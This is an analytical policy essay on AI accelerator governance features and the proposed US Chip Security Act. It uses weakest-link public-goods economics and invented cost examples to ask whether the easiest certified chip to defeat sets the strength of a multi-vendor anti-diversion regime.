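# Does the Weakest Certified AI Chip Set the Strength of a Multi-Vendor Governance Regime?

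## Governance features on AI chips and who would certify them

An AI accelerator is a data-centre chip that operators run by the thousands to train AI models and serve them to users. Nvidia is the largest vendor, and AMD and Intel sell competing products. Google and Amazon design their own accelerators, the TPU and Trainium, which they have mostly kept in their own data centres and rented out. The United States has restricted exports of the most capable accelerators to China since 2022. The security concern is that irresponsible actors could use advanced AI for mass surveillance, cyberattacks and the design of biological weapons, according to *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The US government also wants to keep its lead over China in AI, but Chinese companies have repeatedly found ways round the restrictions,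 according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

One way around export controls on AI chips is diversion, which means moving a chip to a place or user that its export terms forbid. For example, a vendor ships chips legally to a permitted country, and somebody there sends them on. US prosecutors have alleged schemes worth billions of dollars. A governance feature is a function in a chip, its firmware (the low-level software that starts and runs the hardware) or its software that lets a regulator verify or restrict where or how someone uses the chip. By December 2026 Congress was close to passing the Chip Security Act, which would require some safeguard against diversion on every vendor's exported AI chips. The vendors' chips differ in design and age, so some will be easier to cheat than others, which raises the question of whether the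 easiest chip to cheat sets the strength of the whole regime.

### Proving what a chip is and roughly where it is

Most proposals start from attestation, a signed statement by which a chip proves its identity and the state of its firmware. At the factory, the manufacturer gives each chip a secret key and vouches for the matching public key. When the chip starts up, a protected circuit computes a digital fingerprint of the firmware being loaded. Later a verifier, which could be a server run by the vendor or a regulator, sends the chip a fresh random number to prevent anyone from replaying an old answer. The chip uses its secret key to sign the number and the fingerprint together, then sends back the result. The verifier checks the signature against the public key and the fingerprint against a list of approved firmware. This depends on the secret key staying inside the chip, because anyone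 who obtains it can produce valid statements on another machine.

Attestation alone gives no location. Ping-based location verification adds a clock. A trusted server at a known place sends the random number and starts timing, the chip signs and replies, and the server stops timing when the reply arrives. No signal outruns light, so the elapsed time puts a ceiling on the distance:

d ≤ c × (t − p) / 2

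Here d is the distance between server and chip, c is the speed of light, t is the measured round-trip time and p is the least time the chip needs to sign. Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond. If t − p is 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,500 km of the server, and probably within 1,000 km, since light travels about a third slower in optical fibre. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip that replies this fast to a server in Singapore cannot be in Shenzhen.

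The reply time sets only a maximum distance between the chip and the server. Congestion or deliberate delay can make a chip look farther away than it is, but never nearer, so a late reply does not establish where the chip is, and honest customers need a server close by to prove their location. This is harder near some borders. Hanoi is less than 200 km from the Chinese border, and a server there would need replies within about a millisecond to exclude a site in China. The timing also limits only the distance to whatever device holds the key, which is the chip only if the key has never left it.

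Such checks look cheap to run. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), judges timing methods the most promising of those it compares and estimates that a software-only version would cost under $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. But the strength of the regime depends on how much a cheat would have to spend, which that estimate doesn't cover.

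Two further features would go beyond verification. Usage licensing would make a chip stop working unless the vendor or a regulator periodically renewed its key. An off-switch would let the vendor or regulator disable a chip remotely.

### Detecting diversion and preventing use

A location check detects diversion and gives officials information that someone must then act on, by visiting the buyer, refusing the next shipment or prosecuting. The diverted chip keeps running in the meantime. Licensing and off-switches aim to prevent a stolen or smuggled chip from being used, which would make it worth little to whoever holds it.

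A feature that prevents violations, such as a licence or an off-switch, needs a more secure chip than one that detects them, such as a location check. The holder can defeat a preventive feature by unlocking the chip once, in private, with as much time as the job takes. Defeating a location check means sending false answers for as long as the regulator keeps checking, and a chip that stops responding draws attention to the company that bought it. Detection can therefore rely partly on inspectors and on the buyer's wish to purchase again.

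The Chip Security Act would let officials detect where chips are but not disable them, as Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) points out, citing a report by MIT Technology Review. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, plans a stricter one for 2027 that would require each advanced processor to verify a licence before connecting.

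Neither kind of feature can show who benefits from a chip if it checks only the chip's location. A company can rent computing power abroad without importing any components (TecnoAndroid, 2026). The US Commerce Department targeted such rentals separately in November 2026, with rules on remote access that also require a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil.

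### Two adversaries

A smuggler who wants to make a profit cares about the defeat cost, which is what an adversary spends per chip to make a governance feature useless, including a share of any one-off development cost. If an attack costs D to develop and m to repeat on each chip, and the adversary applies it to N chips, the defeat cost is D/N + m. Suppose, with invented figures, that D is $5 million and m is $200. Over 10,000 chips the defeat cost is $700 each, which is small compared with the tens of thousands of dollars an accelerator sells for. Over 50 chips it is about $100,000 each, which would make the smuggling unprofitable. The smuggler therefore wants either a reusable defeat, meaning an attack that is costly to develop once but cheap to repeat on every chip of the same model, or a way to deceive people without tampering with the chip. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking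 of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* describes an alleged scheme of deception, in which people associated with the server maker Super Micro used falsified paperwork and dummy server shells, and sent the real machines onward after the inspections.

A state's engineers can open a chip's package in a laboratory, study the circuits for months and destroy samples along the way, and the state may value a modest number of working accelerators far above their market price. CNAS warns that commercial security features are not typically built to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware. It classifies the settings for such features as minimally, covertly or openly adversarial, and a feature that is good enough for a minimally adversarial setting may be useless in an openly adversarial one. A state laboratory can also develop a reusable defeat and pass it on to a smuggler, who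 then pays only m.

### The Chip Security Act

Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the bill in the House in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, objected that month that the requirements were new, untested and potentially unworkable. Foster later told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said privately that they could comply but never put it in writing. Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

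Supporters then turned to the annual defence bill. In June, Huizenga (2026) offered the chip text for the House version in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. It does not seem to have reached the floor, since his entry in House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800*, a list of floor amendments, deals with missile technology for Australia and Britain. The House passed its defence bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, but that result is not a measure of support for chip tracking.

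In the talks to reconcile the House and Senate versions, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include the Act in the final package, Maggie Eastland reported for Bloomberg on 4 December 2026. Her sources said that the bill had changed little but did not say from which version. At that point Congress had not yet published the package or voted on it. Passage looked likely, but the June amendment remains only a guide to the probable law.

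Under the June text, the rules would cover chips and computers in the existing export-control classes for advanced computing, along with functionally equivalent items, provided that their makers design or market them for data centres. They would not cover ordinary central processors or network switches. The definition names no company, so AMD and Google accelerators in the right class would be covered as well as Nvidia's. The rules would apply to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, but not to chips inside the United States. Within a year of enactment, the Secretary of Commerce would have to require each covered product to have a "chip security mechanism" that allows reliable verification of whether anyone has illegally diverted the product.

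That phrase covers more than electronics. The amendment lists these options:

- periodic on-site audits or inventories at the approved destination;
- periodic attestations by a US-headquartered company, or another entity that the Secretary considers reliable, that all its chips are accounted for;
- ping-based location verification through a trusted server, using secure software or firmware;
- other mechanisms, or combinations, that the Secretary finds can show with significant confidence that no illegal diversion has occurred.

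The attestations in the second item are a company's statements about its stock, not cryptographic attestations. Commerce would choose among the items, as Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal training, observes of the similar March version in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. Rehman also points out that an owner who can see a periodic inspection coming has time to move the evidence. Commerce could set different mechanisms for different regions and parties. The text would allow a regime of audits and company statements with hardly any governance features on the chips.

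Two rules of construction limit the amendment further. Under them, nothing in it directs the Secretary to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functioning, such as a kill switch or geofencing, which would confine a chip to a permitted area, or to mandate a location feature that "requires physical changes to hardware". The rules don't ban such requirements, so Commerce might argue that it could impose them under other powers. It would have little reason to try in the first year, because the first requirements must use techniques that are feasible on the date of enactment, and CNAS estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to harden their chips adequately against tampering. The amendment provides for later enhancements, after an assessment that must include the expected cost of circumventing each method, but Commerce could take up to four years from enactment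 to require the first of them.

Early governance features would therefore rely on the security that each vendor's chips already have. The location software may be new, but it depends on key storage, start-up checks and physical protection that the vendor designed earlier for other purposes, such as protecting a cloud customer's data. Two products could run the same ping protocol and pass the same functional test but differ greatly in robustness, meaning how much effort an attacker would need to defeat the feature.

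### What the vendors offer now

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, introduced in December 2025 and made generally available in May 2026, is the most visible tool. Customers install an open-source program on their servers. The program reads data about the chips without altering anything and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. Tom's Hardware describes the location function as an estimate from chip data and network delays, which makes it similar to the ping method. Nvidia began Fleet Intelligence as a management aid for customers and does not automatically receive location data from all of them.

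On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, meaning cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI computing, to use its Fleet Intelligence tool (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). It also promised to keep checking customers' sites after delivery. Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence monitors more than 100,000 chips, but this number does not show whether the tool would catch a determined cheat. The company has not said when the requirement will take effect or how it will verify location in an audit.

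According to TecnoAndroid, which refers to an Nvidia technical post of 11 May 2026, Fleet Intelligence supports the Hopper (H100 and H200), Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but offers cryptographic attestation only on the latter two. This claim comes from a single secondary account, and the H100 itself can perform attestation, a function Nvidia built for customers who process confidential data. The gap may therefore lie in the tool and be fixable with a software update. Until it is fixed, Nvidia's service has weaker grounds for trusting a report about a Hopper chip, because the report passes through software on a machine that the customer controls. Differences in strength can thus arise even within one vendor's range.

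Evidence on the other vendors is thinner and older. CNAS wrote in January 2024 that chips from AMD and Intel, like Nvidia's, already had many of the functions that governance features need, and that Google used on-chip mechanisms to verify remotely that chips in its data centres were uncompromised. Its summary does not mention Amazon, which relies on its own Nitro security hardware in the servers that house its accelerators. These statements show that some of the firms had the building blocks, but not whether any of the four now offers a location service like Nvidia's or how hard one would be to defeat. Google and Amazon may not need a location service for the accelerators they keep. A US-headquartered company that controls, operates, repairs and disposes of its own chips abroad could satisfy the June text with periodic statements, if Commerce accepted them. AMD and Intel, which sell hardware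 to others, would more often depend on audits at the customer's site or on a feature in the product.

### Who would certify

Under the June text, Commerce would decide which kinds of mechanism suffice, but nobody would certify a chip. The amendment sets up no testing laboratory, certificate or register of approved products. It uses the verb "certifies" only for a US company vouching for its own control over its chips. A "certified accelerator" is therefore still a proposal, with details yet to be settled.

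CNAS sketched parts of a certification scheme. It wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency, to lead a working group and write technical standards, and the government's cybersecurity agency to organise attacks on the features and pay outsiders for finding flaws. Commerce would then grant export licences for particular regions according to the device's security features. Such a scheme could be pass-fail, reporting only whether a product met a fixed requirement, or graded, placing each product at one of several published levels of robustness. Commerce could probably introduce either by regulation, since the June text lets the Secretary judge which mechanisms deserve significant confidence.

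## The case that the weakest certified chip sets the limit

Suppose Commerce adopted a certification scheme and approved accelerators from several vendors for export to the same countries. On the weakest-product claim, that regime would be exactly as strong as the certified chip with the lowest defeat cost, however robust the others were. No single paper seems to make the whole argument for AI chips, so this section reconstructs it, drawing in part on economists who study public goods and analysts who model terrorist attacks.

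### From four premises to the weakest chip

Let a regime's strength be the least that an adversary must spend per chip, on top of the purchase price, to end up with N working chips whose governance features no longer matter. The premises are:

1. The adversary moves after the defender. Vendors design their chips and the regulator publishes its list before the adversary chooses what to attack.
2. The adversary can compare the certified chips well enough to tell which has the lowest defeat cost.
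3. The adversary can use any of the certified chips for its purpose.
4. The adversary can get N of the easiest chip.

The regime's strength then equals the lowest defeat cost on the list. The adversary can identify the chip that is easiest to defeat, obtain enough of them and put them to work, so it never has to spend more than that. It can't spend less, because every other chip costs at least as much to defeat, and mixing two products would require developing two attacks instead of one. On these premises, hardening any chip except the easiest doesn't strengthen the regime, and approving another product can only weaken it or leave it unchanged.

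### An example with three chips

The defeat cost is again m per chip plus the one-off development cost, now written F, spread over N chips:

defeat cost = m + F / N

The figures below are invented, with N at 10,000.

| Chip | F | F / N | m | Defeat cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $50 million | $5,000 | $2,000 | $7,000 |
| B | $2 million | $200 | $200 | $400 |
| C | $10 million | $1,000 | $500 | $1,500 |

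The regime's strength is $400 per chip. By choosing B, the adversary frees 10,000 accelerators for $4 million in total.

Suppose A's vendor redesigns its chip so that F rises tenfold, to $500 million. A's defeat cost rises to $52,000, but the regime's defeat cost stays at $400, because anyone who could use B would attack B instead. Suppose instead that B's vendor raises F to $20 million and m to $1,000. B's defeat cost rises by $2,600, to $3,000, but the regime's rises by only $1,100, to $1,500, because C is now the easiest chip to defeat.

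The easiest chip to defeat can also differ from one adversary to another. Suppose a fourth chip has no reusable defeat, so an adversary must attack each unit separately for $3,000. Someone who wants 10,000 chips would still choose the original B, at $400 per chip. Someone who wants 100 would choose the fourth chip, because B would cost them $20,200 per chip. The switch comes at about 700 chips, so a regulator who ranks products with a large smuggling ring in mind could misjudge which one a small buyer would attack.

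F protects a chip model only until somebody shares the attack, but everyone who uses the attack pays m on every chip. Once somebody has shared it, a smuggler pays $2,000 per chip for A, whether F was $50 million or $500 million.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) offers one proposal for raising m. It would put the accelerator in an enclosure that responds to tampering by wiping the chip's secret keys and, optionally, disabling the chip permanently. With that option, the adversary loses a chip in each failed attack. If a chip costs $30,000 and one attempt in four fails, the adversary loses one chip for every three it frees, which adds $10,000 to m. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some variant is technically feasible, but they expect early versions may have to compromise on security.

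### Which premise carries most weight

The premise about timing is probably right. A vendor settles a chip's security hardware during design and the chip stays in service for years, so an adversary can wait, buy samples and study them.

The premise that adversaries can compare chips is weaker for a small smuggler but mostly holds for a large buyer, which has good reason to find out which chip is weakest. An adversary that picked among A, B and C at random would pay about $2,970 per chip on average, while one that knew the weakest would pay $400. Over 10,000 chips, the difference is nearly $26 million, which would pay for a lot of testing.

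Supply matters more. Suppose the adversary needs 10,000 chips but can find only 6,000 of B. Using those and making up the rest with C would require developing both attacks, at a total cost of $15.2 million, while using C alone would cost $15 million. The shortage of B therefore raises the regime's strength from $400 to $1,500 per chip, even though B could supply more than half the chips the adversary needs. (The adversary might instead settle for 6,000 B chips, at about $530 each.) A shortage of the easiest chip to attack thus strengthens the regime, but usually only to the level of the next-easiest chip.

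The argument depends most on the premise that the adversary can use any certified chip. Without it, comparing defeat costs would not show that the weakest chip sets the limit. If an adversary's software runs only on A, the adversary faces a cost of $7,000 whether or not B is on the list. How far the premise holds depends on differences in price and usefulness between accelerators, which the formula leaves out and research into the chips' weaknesses would not reveal.

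### The weakest link in economics

The economist Jack Hirshleifer introduced the weakest-link rule in a 1983 paper on public goods, whose benefits a whole community shares. Brooks retells Hirshleifer's main example in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*. The inhabitants of a low-lying island called Anarchia each build a dyke along their own stretch of coast. If the sea comes over the lowest dyke, it floods the whole island, so the height of that dyke determines how well everyone is protected.

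Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, a correction to one diagram in the original paper, writes the rule as:

X = min xᵢ

Here xᵢ is what person i contributes and X is what the community gets. With two islanders, neither wants to build higher than the other because the extra height would be wasted. They could settle at any matching height from zero up to the most the less willing islander would build, and Hirshleifer takes the top of that range as the equilibrium. The efficient height lies between the two islanders' maximums, so when they differ, the less willing one tends to hold protection below the efficient level.

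Hirshleifer's result assumes that every islander wants to stay dry, and it takes the minimum rule as given. The rule holds for dykes because the sea presses on all of them at once, so the lowest one fails without anyone having to look for it. A smuggler has to find the weakest chip, buy it and be able to use it, so the argument needs the four premises to show that the minimum rule also applies to chips.

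When the premises only partly hold, an intermediate rule may fit better. Hirshleifer describes a family of rules in which the community gets a weighted sum of the contributions, ranked from smallest to largest. The weakest-link rule gives the smallest contribution a weight of one and the others zero, while ordinary addition gives every contribution a weight of one. Under intermediate rules, the smallest contribution matters most, but the larger ones still count. A chip regime would fall in this range if, for example, some adversaries could use B and others could not.

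Brooks objects that the island doesn't obey Hirshleifer's rule. An islander who wants more protection can build a dyke along the inland border of his land as well as along his coast. This costs more, but it keeps him dry whatever his neighbour does. A chip vendor can similarly make its own product so robust that smugglers leave it alone, which might save it from penalties and bad publicity. But this protects only the vendor. The computing power that the adversary obtains harms the public, and that harm is the same whichever vendor made the chip.

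Varian (2004), in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applies the weakest-link rule to computer systems whose reliability depends on the effort of several people. Person i gains vᵢ if the system works and pays cᵢ for each unit of effort xᵢ. Under the weakest-link rule, the chance that the system works is P(min xᵢ), where P rises with effort but by less and less. Each person therefore maximises:

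vᵢ × P(min xᵢ) − cᵢ × xᵢ

Everybody has a level of effort beyond which more isn't worth the cost. Below that level, a person's best choice is to match whoever does least. Varian proves that in the best equilibrium the person with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost sets the reliability of the whole system.

A small invented case shows how much this can matter. Suppose three vendors each value a working regime at 1, their costs per unit of effort are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and the success rate at effort x is P(x) = 1 − e⁻ˣ. Acting alone, they would want success rates of 90%, 80% and 40%. Under the weakest-link rule, they all stop at 40%. The common level that maximises their combined payoff is 70%. At that level, the high-cost vendor would be slightly worse off than if it did nothing, so it would have a reason to oppose a common standard unless somebody compensated it.

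Varian also shows that when everyone has the same costs and benefits, voluntary effort under the weakest-link rule is already efficient. Nobody can free-ride, because a person who does less lowers their own protection along with everyone else's. Experiments seem to support this. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, had participants contribute one after another under different rules. Their theory predicted the least free riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under a best-shot rule, where only the largest contribution counts, and their results strongly confirmed it.

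This reassuring result applies to chips only if vendors want the regime to succeed. If the high-cost vendor in the invented case values success at 0.5 instead of 1, its first unit of effort costs more than the vendor gains from it, so it makes no effort. The other two vendors then have no reason to make any effort either, and the success rate drops from 40% to zero.

### An attacker that watches the defences

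Neither the island nor Varian's weakest-link model includes anyone who chooses a target. Bier (2005) adds such an attacker in *Choosing What to Protect*, a report for a terrorism research centre at the University of Southern California. A defender spends money on protecting two assets, and the attacker sees what the defender has done before attacking one of them. An attack on asset i succeeds with probability pᵢ, which falls as the defender spends more on protecting it, and a success is worth aᵢ to the attacker. The attacker therefore picks the asset with the higher aᵢ × pᵢ. The defender knows its own losses but can only guess how much the attacker values each asset. Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson (2007) published the full model under the same title.

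The main finding is that protecting one asset makes an attack on the other more likely. In Bier's example, screening containers from the ports that ship 80% of US-bound traffic might improve security a good deal if attackers kept using those ports, but it may achieve nothing if they can move to the ports that ship the other 20%. Similarly, tracking most exported accelerators would not stop an adversary who could get enough of the rest.

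In Bier's model, an attacker that values both assets equally attacks the weaker one, where it is more likely to succeed. If it values them differently, it may attack the stronger one. For example, if the attacker values A at 3 and B at 1, and has a 40% chance of success against A and a 90% chance against B, it would attack A, because the expected gain is 1.2 rather than 0.9. Equal values correspond to the premise that the adversary can use any certified chip, so the weakest-product claim depends heavily on that premise.

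Bier concludes that an asset can be too secure, because assets may differ in value. Extra protection on a minor target may push the attacker towards one where a successful attack does more damage. Similarly, a regulator might do harm by hardening an old, slow accelerator if smugglers then turned to a faster one.

The attacker in Bier's model strikes once, while a smuggler can repeat an attack on thousands of chips. The model also omits the attacker's spending, which is all that a defeat cost measures. Only the defender's investment affects the chance of success. A later paper with the same title, *Choosing what to protect*, comes closer to chip smuggling by letting both sides spend and giving the attacker a different unit cost for each asset.

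Powell (2009), in *Sequential, nonzero-sum "Blotto"*, proves that a defender who must commit a limited budget before such an attacker moves should keep the attacker's best available payoff as low as possible, even if the two sides value the targets differently. In the three-chip example, this means working on B until it is as hard to defeat as C, and then on both together. But Bier's main model and Powell's both have a single defender who decides where the money goes, and AI chips have no such defender. The regulator can set requirements, but it can't move engineers from A's vendor to work on B.

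Raising the minimum also doesn't guarantee less diversion. Bier adds a version in which the attacker gives up if no target is worth more than the cost of attacking it. Varian reaches a similar result for one defender and one attacker: the attacker gives up if its ratio of cost to benefit is higher than the defender's. Suppose a smuggler would make $10,000 on each diverted accelerator before paying to defeat it. Raising the regime's minimum defeat cost from $400 to $1,500 would only reduce the smuggler's maximum profit per chip from $9,600 to $8,500. To deter this smuggler, every chip on the list would need a defeat cost above $10,000, and in the example even A's is lower than that.

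### Why vendors may spend too little

In Varian's terms, vendors have a high cost of effort (c) and get little value from the result (v). A vendor that makes its governance feature more robust pays for the engineering, the extra hardware and any delay to the product. Most of the benefit goes to the public, because hostile states and criminals get less computing power. The vendor earns as much from a chip that is later smuggled as from one that isn't, at least until someone discovers the smuggling. Honest customers gain little from a feature that constrains them, and dishonest customers would prefer a weak feature.

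The minimum rule adds a second problem, which is that most vendors' effort has no effect on the regime's strength. A's vendor could spend heavily out of public spirit and the regime's strength would still be $400. Only B's vendor can raise that figure, and only until B overtakes C, yet it keeps little of the gain.

Vendors do have some reasons of their own to invest. Petrie and colleagues point out that customers' demand for security has already led to confidential computing, in which the hardware encrypts data and models while it works on them. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest that vendors could also use governance features to enforce their own terms of service, for example against customers who connect gaming chips for AI training. They add that if regulators trusted the features, they might let vendors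 sell to more countries.

These motives would lead vendors to build in some robustness, but probably not enough. A vendor can win confidential-computing customers with protection that would not withstand an attack by a state laboratory, and CNAS warned that commercial security features usually would not. Vendors can enforce their terms of service well enough if cheating is inconvenient for most customers. O'Gara and colleagues, by contrast, want mechanisms that can withstand skilled and well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, and they list tamper resistance among the open problems. The hope of wider markets is a stronger motive, but it has the same flaw as the regime itself, because if regulators relax controls for all certified chips, B's vendor gets the new customers too.

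Bier's model predicts the opposite when each asset has its own defender. Separate defenders spend too much because each bears the loss from an attack on its own asset and gains by driving the attacker to someone else's. She suggests that the US Postal Service may have shifted some risk to private carriers such as Federal Express when it made the mail more secure. Today's chip vendors differ from Bier's defenders because they mostly don't bear the loss when somebody diverts their chips.

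Governments could change that by heavily fining a vendor for each of its chips found in a forbidden place. The vendor would then want its chips to be harder to defeat than its rivals', so that smugglers would choose the rivals' chips instead. Bier regards this kind of competition as wasteful. In a chip regime, though, vendors trying to avoid having the weakest product would raise the minimum strength, which might justify some waste.

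Varian's analysis of liability suggests that the form of the penalty matters. Under strict liability, a party pays for a failure however careful it was. He finds that this doesn't generally lead to the right level of effort in the weakest-link case, partly because a party who expects full compensation for a failure has no reason to help prevent it. A negligence rule works better, with an authority setting a standard of care and anyone who falls short of it paying the others' losses if the system fails. If everyone else meets the standard, each party's best choice is to meet it too. A certification requirement could serve as the standard, provided that the certifier can tell how robust a product is.

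This argument rests on incentives rather than data on what vendors spend. Political pressure can also matter a lot. Nvidia's new requirement for foreign neoclouds came while Congress was settling the final text of the Chip Security Act, although the timing doesn't prove that the bill was the reason.

### Old chips from strong vendors

The regime's strength is the minimum across certified products, not across companies. In the three-chip example, B could be the previous generation of A, from the same vendor. Even if that vendor had the best security engineers in the industry, B would still set the regime's strength at $400.

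Older chips are likely candidates for the weakest certified chip. A vendor can update their software but not their circuits. Attackers have had longer to study them, and somebody may already have paid F. Many may also be in circulation, which would let an adversary spread F over more chips. Security features also seem to arrive one generation at a time. When Petrie and colleagues wrote in April 2025, confidential computing on GPUs did not yet cover work spread across several chips, and Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would add this. Fleet Intelligence reportedly lacks cryptographic attestation for Hopper chips, which fits this pattern. Neither gap proves that a Hopper chip would be cheaper to defeat than a newer one.

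Keeping old generations on the list also lengthens it, and a longer list tends to have a lower minimum defeat cost. Varian shows that under the weakest-link rule, a system becomes less reliable as the number of contributors with differing costs grows, because the chance of including a very high-cost one goes up. Suppose that each product's defeat cost is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and $10,000, independently of the others. The expected minimum is $5,000 with one product, $2,500 with three and $1,000 with nine. Real products aren't independent, since one vendor's generations often share parts of their design, so the minimum would probably fall more slowly as the list grew. But an adversary who found a flaw in a shared part could spread the cost of one attack over several products.

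## The case that something else sets the limit

The weakest-product claim compares chips by defeat cost alone. But an adversary wants computing power, and it also has to pay for the chips. An accelerator's price is far higher than most of the defeat costs in the earlier examples, so a chip that is cheap to defeat may still be a poor buy. The adversary may also be able to get computing power without attacking a chip.

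### When chips are poor substitutes

Adding price and usefulness to the basic formula gives:

cost per usable unit = (p + m + F/N) / u

Here p is the chip's price and u is the usable share of performance, meaning the useful work the adversary gets from the chip as a share of what it would get from the best chip on the list. Take two invented chips:

| Chip | p | u | F | m | Cost per usable unit at 1,000 chips | Cost per usable unit at 100,000 chips |
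|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $30,000 | 1 | $50 million | $2,000 | $82,000 | $32,500 |
| B | $25,000 | 0.75 | $2 million | $200 | about $36,300 | about $33,600 |

A small smuggler who wants 1,000 chips would choose B, since developing an attack on A would cost $50,000 per chip. A state that wants 100,000 chips might well attack A. At that scale the development cost is only $500 per chip, and A's better performance outweighs its higher price and stronger protection. The switch comes where the two costs are equal:

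32,000 + 50,000,000/N = 33,600 + 2,666,667/N

This gives N ≈ 29,600. (A buyer who needs a fixed amount of computing would have to buy a third more of B than of A, which moves the switch to 30,000 A chips.)

Without governance features, both adversaries would buy A at $30,000 per usable unit, because B would cost them $33,333. The features therefore add about $6,300 to the smuggler's cost and $2,500 to the state's. B's defeat cost is $2,200 per chip for the smuggler and $220 for the state. A regulator who took the lowest defeat cost as the regime's strength would underestimate it in both cases, and by a factor of eleven for the state.

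These results are sensitive to u, B's usable share. If u were 0.8 instead of 0.75, B would be cheaper than A at every scale. If it were 0.6, the switch to A would come at about 4,700 chips.

Software is one reason u may be low. Much AI software relies on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, while AMD and Google have their own platforms. Common frameworks such as PyTorch hide part of the difference, so an ordinary model may need few changes, but engineers usually have to rewrite and retune the routines that make large-scale training efficient. This can be done, since Anthropic uses accelerators from Nvidia, Google and Amazon. But Anthropic has skilled engineers and the vendors' help, which a smuggler's customer may not have. For the same reason, a vendor's benchmark wouldn't establish u for an adversary.

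Moving the software is largely a one-off cost, so like F it adds the most per unit for small buyers. If moving an adversary's software to B cost $20 million, B would cost about $62,900 per usable unit at 1,000 chips and $33,900 at 100,000. Smugglers who resell chips don't move the software themselves, but they would get a lower price for B if their customers had already built everything on Nvidia's software.

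Networking matters because training a large model spreads the work over thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. A chip with slow links may perform well alone but badly in a large cluster, so u can fall as N rises. This obstacle may be shrinking. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 proposed mechanisms, reports that start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. It is unclear whether such methods can keep up with the most advanced models. Running a finished model usually needs fewer chips working together, so slow links would limit that use less.

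Defenders of the weakest-product claim can answer that the easiest chip to defeat may be an older one from the same vendor, which runs much the same software. Suppose A's previous generation sells for $15,000, does half as much work and has B's values for F and m. It would cost $34,400 per usable unit at 1,000 chips and about $30,400 at 100,000, which is less than A or B at both scales. Even the state would probably choose the weak product in this case, although the calculation leaves out electricity and floor space for twice as many chips.

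A weak chip can also matter when nobody chooses it. If only A and B are on the list, the state attacks A at $32,500. If A's vendor makes its chip harder to defeat, the state's cost can rise by only about $1,100 before B becomes cheaper. The weakest-product claim therefore holds if it is amended to say that the certified chip with the lowest cost per usable unit sets the limit. Which chip that is depends on how many the adversary wants and what it can do with them.

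### Computing power without an attack on a chip

The defeat cost no longer matters if an adversary can rent computing power abroad, since a location check doesn't show who is using the chip. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) calls such access a path of least resistance for companies that export rules bar from buying chips. Renting used to be widely regarded as legal. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) recounts that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, had advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to its rules.

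BIS changed its position with the remote-access rule of November 2026. Under the rule, anyone supplying advanced chips needs a licence if they know a data centre will use them to give a company based in China, or in certain other restricted countries, access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure regulators calculate from a chip's specifications. That threshold equals the maximum output of about 750 H100 chips (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026, citing TechCrunch). The rule also covers access through an intermediary, and it counts data centres together if they share computing resources or workloads (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026).

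A restricted company could try to stay below the threshold by splitting its work among unconnected data centres. Ansari cites a RAND calculation that a developer could in theory have hidden the training of BLOOM, a large language model, by splitting it into 58 smaller runs. That calculation concerned rules on reporting training runs, but a company could split rentals the same way. It could also rent under another name. The rule relies on data centres to check who owns their customers, and exporters are expected to keep records of those checks. The rule's legal basis is also uncertain, because BIS had backed a separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give the agency authority over such rentals.

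False end users are also cheap to create. Burga, a fellow at the Institute for Progress, points out in the proposal *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* that a smuggler can set up a shell company online for a few thousand dollars. At the time, a licence exception in the AI Diffusion Rule was due to let each firm in many countries import up to 1,700 H100-equivalents a year. If a shell company cost $5,000 and used its whole allowance, the deception would add about $3 per chip. The government never enforced the rule and has now rescinded it, but shell companies are as cheap as before. *AI Chip Smuggling* (Kozlowskyj, 2026) describes a case in which the FBI arrested three people accused of ordering 750 servers worth about $170 million and falsely certifying that they were not for China.

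A working location check would make this route harder, because a shell company that obtains the chips would still have to defeat the check after moving them. It can avoid the problem by leaving the chips where they are and letting a restricted company use them remotely.

Replica servers, like those in the alleged Super Micro scheme, may fool an inspector who counts boxes, but a replica has no secret key, so it can't pass a cryptographic challenge. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia plans to use its Fleet Intelligence tool to confirm the identity and location of hardware during BIS inspections, which should expose crude replicas. But the June text of the Chip Security Act would let Commerce accept audits without any electronic check. If it did, evading the regime could cost as little as a convincing replica, however well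 the vendor had protected the real chip.

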